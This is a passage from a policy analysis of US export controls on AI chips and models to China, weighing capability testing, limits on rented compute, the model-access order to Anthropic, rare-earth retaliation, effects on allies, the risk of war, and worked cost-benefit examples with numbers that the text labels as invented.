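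Bresnick thinks the "addiction" argument is mistaken because Beijing wants to use American chips while it builds its own industry. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing has approved some imports only if the buyer also purchases a minimum share of Chinese chips. They expect the H200 to be a stopgap for China. The American Enterprise Institute, which published Scissors and Wong's article, also published *You Can't Addict Someone Who Wants Their Own Lab*.

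American officials also undermined the plan by describing it in public. Triolo writes that Beijing reacted badly to the talk of addiction and probably told companies not to buy the H20.

### Control what AI systems can demonstrably do

Gupta and Reddie think the debate about chips relies on the wrong measure of danger. They call it the "LLM Mirage" to believe that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the compute used to build it, and that restricting compute is therefore enough to prevent misuse.

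Gupta and Reddie's practical objection, one of two, is that compute limits miss weapons that need little compute, such as Ukraine's AI-guided drones. If guidance software cuts the number of $1,000 drones needed to destroy a $3 million tank from nine to two (both prices are invented), the cost of destroying the tank falls from $9,000 to $2,000. This kind of change, in which cheap weapons destroy expensive ones, depends very little on frontier models. Gupta and Reddie consider it especially dangerous for the United States because its forces rely on aircraft carriers and other costly equipment.

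Their political objection is that Washington never defined the harm it wanted to prevent. Officials could therefore drop the diffusion rule and approve the H200 without showing that any harm had become less likely, and the debate became a negotiation over business interests. BIS's explanations support this objection, since its January 2026 rule names no weapon or military task.

Gupta and Reddie propose to start from a definition of weaponisation that does not mention compute. An AI system meets it if somebody intentionally uses the system for certain effects, or if the system has an "objective immediate capability" to produce them, whatever its developer intended. The effects are:

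- physical, digital or psychological harm, which covers violence, cyber attacks, and propaganda that could incite violence or disrupt elections
- an asymmetric advantage in conflict, meaning one that lets a smaller force neutralise a larger one
- material help with either, such as a large cut in the time, skill or money an attack requires

This approach comes from the law of armed conflict, under which governments review a new weapon by its effects and expected use as well as its physical form. A model that can design a new pathogen would meet the definition even if its developer wanted to cure diseases. A crop-monitoring model would not meet it if adapting the model to find targets took substantial retraining.

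Under the proposal, the government would apply the definition by running "live" benchmarks, tests that it keeps updating as methods improve. Each test would specify the data, the measure of success, the conditions and the hardware. In a chemical test, a system would have to design a new toxic molecule and a way to make it, since describing a known nerve agent proves little. A hacking test would measure how quickly a system finds and exploits flaws in sample software. A targeting test would measure how well it recognises vehicles when its sensors are damaged or jammed.

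Chipmakers that wanted to export a new chip would have to lend it for testing, and owners of large private datasets would have to supply a sample. Outside researchers would then build the best systems they could with these chips and data. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, would run the programme on a secure government computing network. If the tests showed that a group of mid-range chips could be used to find software flaws automatically, the Commerce Department would have to revise its limits immediately. The method could lead to stricter chip controls than today's as easily as looser ones.

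Gupta and Reddie wrote that the AI applications that matter most in a conflict between great powers are specialised systems and "not frontier large language models". The biggest challenge to this claim comes from hacking, one of the three areas they chose for testing. AISI's tests showed that general models trained with enormous compute now lead in hacking. Compute is a reasonable proxy for capability in that area, though still a poor one for drones.

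This counts against their view of compute more than against their tests, which would have picked up the change. Governments have already run similar tests. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe how AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 within a week of its release in July 2026, before Moonshot published the weights. On 41 tasks based on real flaws in Google's V8 software, Kimi K3 never ran its own code, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on about 20. Kimi K3 finished AISI's 32-step network attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished it six or seven times. Officials can learn far more about the danger from these results than from a count of FLOPs, but they had no power to stop Moonshot, a Chinese company, from publishing its model.

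Controls based on forecast capabilities are also hard to enforce at a border, because a customs officer can check a chip's model number but cannot test a system that does not exist yet. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, accepts that regulating capabilities would be more direct, but notes that people often discover them only after training or even after release. Governments use compute as a proxy because they can measure it beforehand. Testing the chip does not fully solve the problem, because an H200 would speed up nearly every military task on the list, along with many harmless ones.

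The definition is also broader than it looks. Gupta and Reddie apply the "asymmetric advantage" part to systems for intelligence analysis and logistics, which could cover almost any good language model. Their exemption for the crop monitor depends on retraining being hard, but the Berkeley team's warship detector needed only 557 pictures and computation that one H200 could do in minutes. Paying researchers to build the best possible systems for dangerous tasks would also create some of the danger that the tests are meant to find.

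Gupta and Reddie warn that developers could tune their systems to the tests. They would also keep compute thresholds, as long as test results determined where to set them, so their proposal works better as a way to justify and revise chip limits than as a replacement for them.

### Control rented compute and models

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the November rule on rented chips as a way to stop companies from getting around the limits on sales. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would confirm the Commerce Department's legal authority over such rentals. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues for several layers of control, including limits on who can use finished models, because people will get around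 any single control.

A company that rents 10,000 chips can train the same model as one that owns them, so a rule that covers only ownership would miss companies that rent.

Closing the gap completely would affect many innocent users. Some experts whom Tang and Tran consulted thought officials might have to set the limit ten times lower if a customer could split a job across ten clusters. For the November rule, that would mean about 76 H200s instead of 760. To find customers who were dividing their work, data centres would also have to compare payments, identities and patterns of use across accounts, including those of universities and start-ups. Other experts in the group thought a well-chosen limit would still not affect ordinary users, since most research takes far less compute than frontier training.

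Restricting one way of getting chips also pushes buyers towards others. Chinese companies that can no longer rent chips may try harder to smuggle them, while companies that can buy H200s have less reason to rent.

The first attempt to control access to a finished model went badly. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable became available abroad again on July 1, with tighter safeguards.

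Officials had a plausible reason to act. Reports suggested that someone had found a way around the models' safeguards against hacking, and state hackers had already used Claude in the 2025 campaign. If the dangerous capability is in the model, controlling the model is more direct than controlling the chips. But Tech Policy Press notes that the letter is not public and that the facts are disputed. Anthropic called the episode a narrow misunderstanding and said other available models could do the same.

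Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in Lawfare that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, and that the United States should concentrate on regulating it at home. Woodward and Rogoyski offer a precedent from the 1990s, when the US government classed strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. The mathematics spread anyway through published papers and free software, and the government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000. Open-weight models spread just as easily, but a closed model kept on its owner's computers does not, so controls on access to it can work for as long as it stays well ahead of the open-weight ones.

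### Lost sales and research funding

Export controls cost American companies money, but the evidence that they have damaged American research is mixed. An April 2024 New York Fed study, which Triolo cites, estimated that affected suppliers of the restricted technologies had lost $130 billion in market value. A CSIS study that November warned that the controls were reducing American companies' market share. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a different CSIS study from the same period, which looked at thirty companies and found no harm to innovation.

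These findings are compatible, because investors can lower their valuation of a company that will sell less in China even if the company maintains its research budget for some years. All three studies predate the H20 and H200 disputes.

The cost of export controls to a seller depends on whether it has other buyers. If AI chips are in short supply, Nvidia loses little because it can sell the chips meant for China elsewhere. Makers of chipmaking machines have fewer other customers. Triolo argues that they suffer most, because Chinese toolmakers can improve their own tools in each Chinese factory that cannot buy American ones.

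### Rare earths and retaliation

China's best-known response has been to restrict exports of rare earths. On April 4, 2025, it began requiring licences to export seven of them and magnets made from them. It widened the controls that October, then suspended the expansion. Triolo blames the American chip controls for these restrictions and thinks China's new system will constrain Washington for a decade.

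American chip rules influenced when China restricted its own exports, though Beijing may have planned the restrictions for years. In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States one day after a new round of American chip controls. Its October 2025 measures came ten days after BIS extended its restrictions to the subsidiaries of listed companies. The link is weaker for the April 2025 measures, which came two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs.

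An export control meant to weaken the PLA could slow American missile production before it weakens the PLA. Triolo writes that all American missile guidance systems contain rare-earth magnets, that Beijing is unlikely ever to license these magnets for American weapons, and that other sources are years away.

Bresnick draws the opposite lesson from the same events. He thinks Washington was frightened and may be giving up a long-term advantage for short-term calm. If China wins a concession every time it threatens to cut off magnets, it has good reason to make the threat again. Both men's arguments support building new magnet factories quickly, since Washington can choose its chip policy more freely once it no longer depends on Chinese magnets.

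China Books Review's *Before parity* predicts that Beijing would see stricter chip controls as a breach of the truce that began at the Busan summit in October 2025. It suggests that the United States could offer China highly controlled access to Mythos in return for restraint.

### What Chinese officials and experts say

China's foreign ministry opposes the controls in general terms. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said in November 2026 that the abuse of export controls disrupts supply chains and serves no one's interests. A participant in unofficial talks between the two countries writes in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* that Chinese policymakers and industry figures treat American chip restrictions as one of the main issues in AI safety.

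In Global Times' *Washington uses Nvidia's Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026), Chinese telecoms analyst Ma Jihua called the questioning of Huang a test of political loyalty that could intimidate other American companies. Another Chinese expert, Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, said in the same article that tighter controls could delay China's access to some high-end chips but "cannot stop the diffusion of technological knowledge". He thinks Washington is "merely" buying time, while raising costs for its allies and weakening American companies.

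Global Times is a state newspaper and would be unlikely to print a Chinese expert who thought the controls were working well, so it is striking that Chen agrees with Bresnick that their main effect is delay. They disagree about whether the delay justifies the drawbacks. Chen also says more controls could speed up Chinese innovation. If Beijing were sure of that, it would have less reason to object to them, although it might still dislike the cost and the insult.

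### Allies and third countries

The United States cannot enforce most of these rules alone. Its chip controls depend on cooperation from Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose companies also lose sales. India's Takshashila Institution argues that the abandoned diffusion rule strained American relations with other countries and encouraged them to look for supplies that Washington could not cut off.

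The order to Anthropic had a similar effect. France's president said European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that countries may turn to Chinese AI, and CEPA writes that European and Asian customers are already looking elsewhere.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, and Europe did so despite decades of alliance with Washington. Few countries can afford to build their own frontier AI. But they can download a Chinese open-weight model for free, and if they did, American companies would lose customers without anyone becoming safer from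 the PLA.

### Could denial make war more likely?

At worst, export controls could lead to a war that would not otherwise have happened. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that states have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They also give good reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not stop the rival's programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. They think the danger would rise sharply if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

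Other evidence points the same way but is inconclusive. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the countries that were behind regularly turned to military force. Players risk nothing by attacking, so they may attack more readily than real leaders would. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports that arms races between established rivals are associated with a markedly higher chance of war, but leaves open whether AI competition will have that effect. Rivals also arm because they already expect to fight, which would produce the same correlation.

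All of these works are about an AI race in general, and chip denial is only one part of it. But a Chinese leader would have the most reason to act early if they believed that AI would soon give the United States a decisive advantage and they could not buy the chips to keep up. The same belief would make denial look most valuable to Washington and most threatening to Beijing.

Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes most of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Some people have long argued that China will hesitate to attack while its industry depends on Taiwanese factories. If China can no longer buy the best chips from those factories, a war that destroys them would hurt China less and the United States more.

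But China still buys many ordinary chips from Taiwan, and its claim to the island is much older than the chip industry. Selling AI chips to China is also risky, since a PLA with better planning and hacking tools might feel more confident of winning. Nobody has a sound estimate of which effect is larger.

### A break-even example

These costs can be set against the benefits in a simple formula. Denial pays when:

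fall in the probability of the harm × size of the harm > cost of denial

All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose a new Chinese military capability would do $2 trillion of harm to the United States and its allies, and five years of denial would cost them $100 billion in lost sales, retaliation and enforcement. Denial breaks even if it lowers the probability of that capability by:

$100 billion ÷ $2 trillion = 5 percentage points

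| Probability without denial | Probability with denial | Fall | Expected benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 2 points | $40 billion | −$60 billion |
| 20% | 15% | 5 points | $100 billion | 0 |
| 10% | 2% | 8 points | $160 billion | +$60 billion |

The most likely threat in this table is the weakest reason to deny chips, because denial hardly changes its likelihood. Justifying a control therefore requires an estimate of how much less likely China would be to build a dangerous system without the chips, as well as a forecast that it will probably build one.

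That fall is the product of several probabilities. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of the capability without denial, a 60 per cent chance that it needs large-scale compute, a 50 per cent chance that controls keep that compute away, and a 50 per cent chance that the PLA finds no substitute, such as an open-weight model:

0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 4.5 percentage points

This fall is worth $90 billion, slightly less than denial costs. If better enforcement raised the chance that controls work from 50 to 80 per cent, the fall would be 7.2 points, worth $144 billion, which is more than the cost. The chance that the PLA needs large-scale compute is close to one for training a leading hacking model but close to zero for guiding a drone, so no amount of enforcement would help with drone guidance.

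Denial may only delay the capability, in which case the benefit depends on the length of the delay. If the harm is $200 billion for each year China has the capability, and the chance of the capability is 30 per cent, each year of delay is worth $60 billion. Denial then breaks even at about 20 months of delay. A nine-month delay would be worth $45 billion. The benefit would be larger if the Pentagon used the time to prepare, as Bresnick recommends, because the capability would then do less harm when it arrived.

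The risk of war can outweigh all the other costs and benefits. If denial raised the chance of a $10 trillion war by half a percentage point, it would add $50 billion to the expected cost and raise the break-even point from 5 points to 7.5. If denial lowered the chance by the same amount, the break-even point would fall to 2.5.

The formula stops being useful when the imagined harm is extreme. If losing a race to superintelligence would cost $100 trillion, denial would need to reduce the chance of losing by only a tenth of a percentage point to be worthwhile, a change far too small to measure. The same reasoning would seem to justify almost any control, and almost any concession that slightly reduced the chance of nuclear war.

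### Decisions that are hard to reverse

The formula also treats denial as a one-time choice, but officials can wait and learn more. Waiting is most valuable when a mistake would be permanent. The United States can refuse to allow a chip's sale today and approve it next year, but it cannot recall chips that have already been sold.

The damage from selling a chip fades over time. If the best chips double in speed every 1.4 years, today's best chip will be about a seventh as fast as the best one available in four years. A model trained on it becomes outdated too, but people can copy the model indefinitely, and an old model may still be good enough for translating intercepts or sorting drone video.

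The loss of a market may be just as permanent. Chinese companies that rewrite their software for Huawei's chips may never return to Nvidia, and a toolmaker that improves by supplying Chinese factories can later compete abroad. To compare the two risks in another invented example, suppose that waiting a year costs $5 billion in sales and carries a 20 per cent chance of permanently losing a $50 billion market. Suppose also that there is a 10 per cent chance that the year's evidence would show the sale to be a $100 billion mistake.

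cost of waiting = $5 billion + 0.2 × $50 billion = $15 billion

benefit of waiting = 0.1 × $100 billion = $10 billion

Selling now looks better. But if Bresnick is right that Beijing will replace American chips whatever Washington does, most of that market is lost anyway. If waiting adds only 5 percentage points to the chance of losing it, the cost of waiting falls to $7.5 billion and waiting is better.

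Renting out chips is easier to reverse than selling them. Tang and Tran note that data centres already measure their customers' use and can, in principle, cut them off immediately. A government worried mainly about permanent mistakes might therefore allow some supervised renting while refusing sales. The January and November 2026 rules instead opened a path for large sales to China and tightened the limits on renting abroad. Supervision has to include what the customer trains, because cutting off a company's access to the chips does not take back a finished model it has already downloaded.
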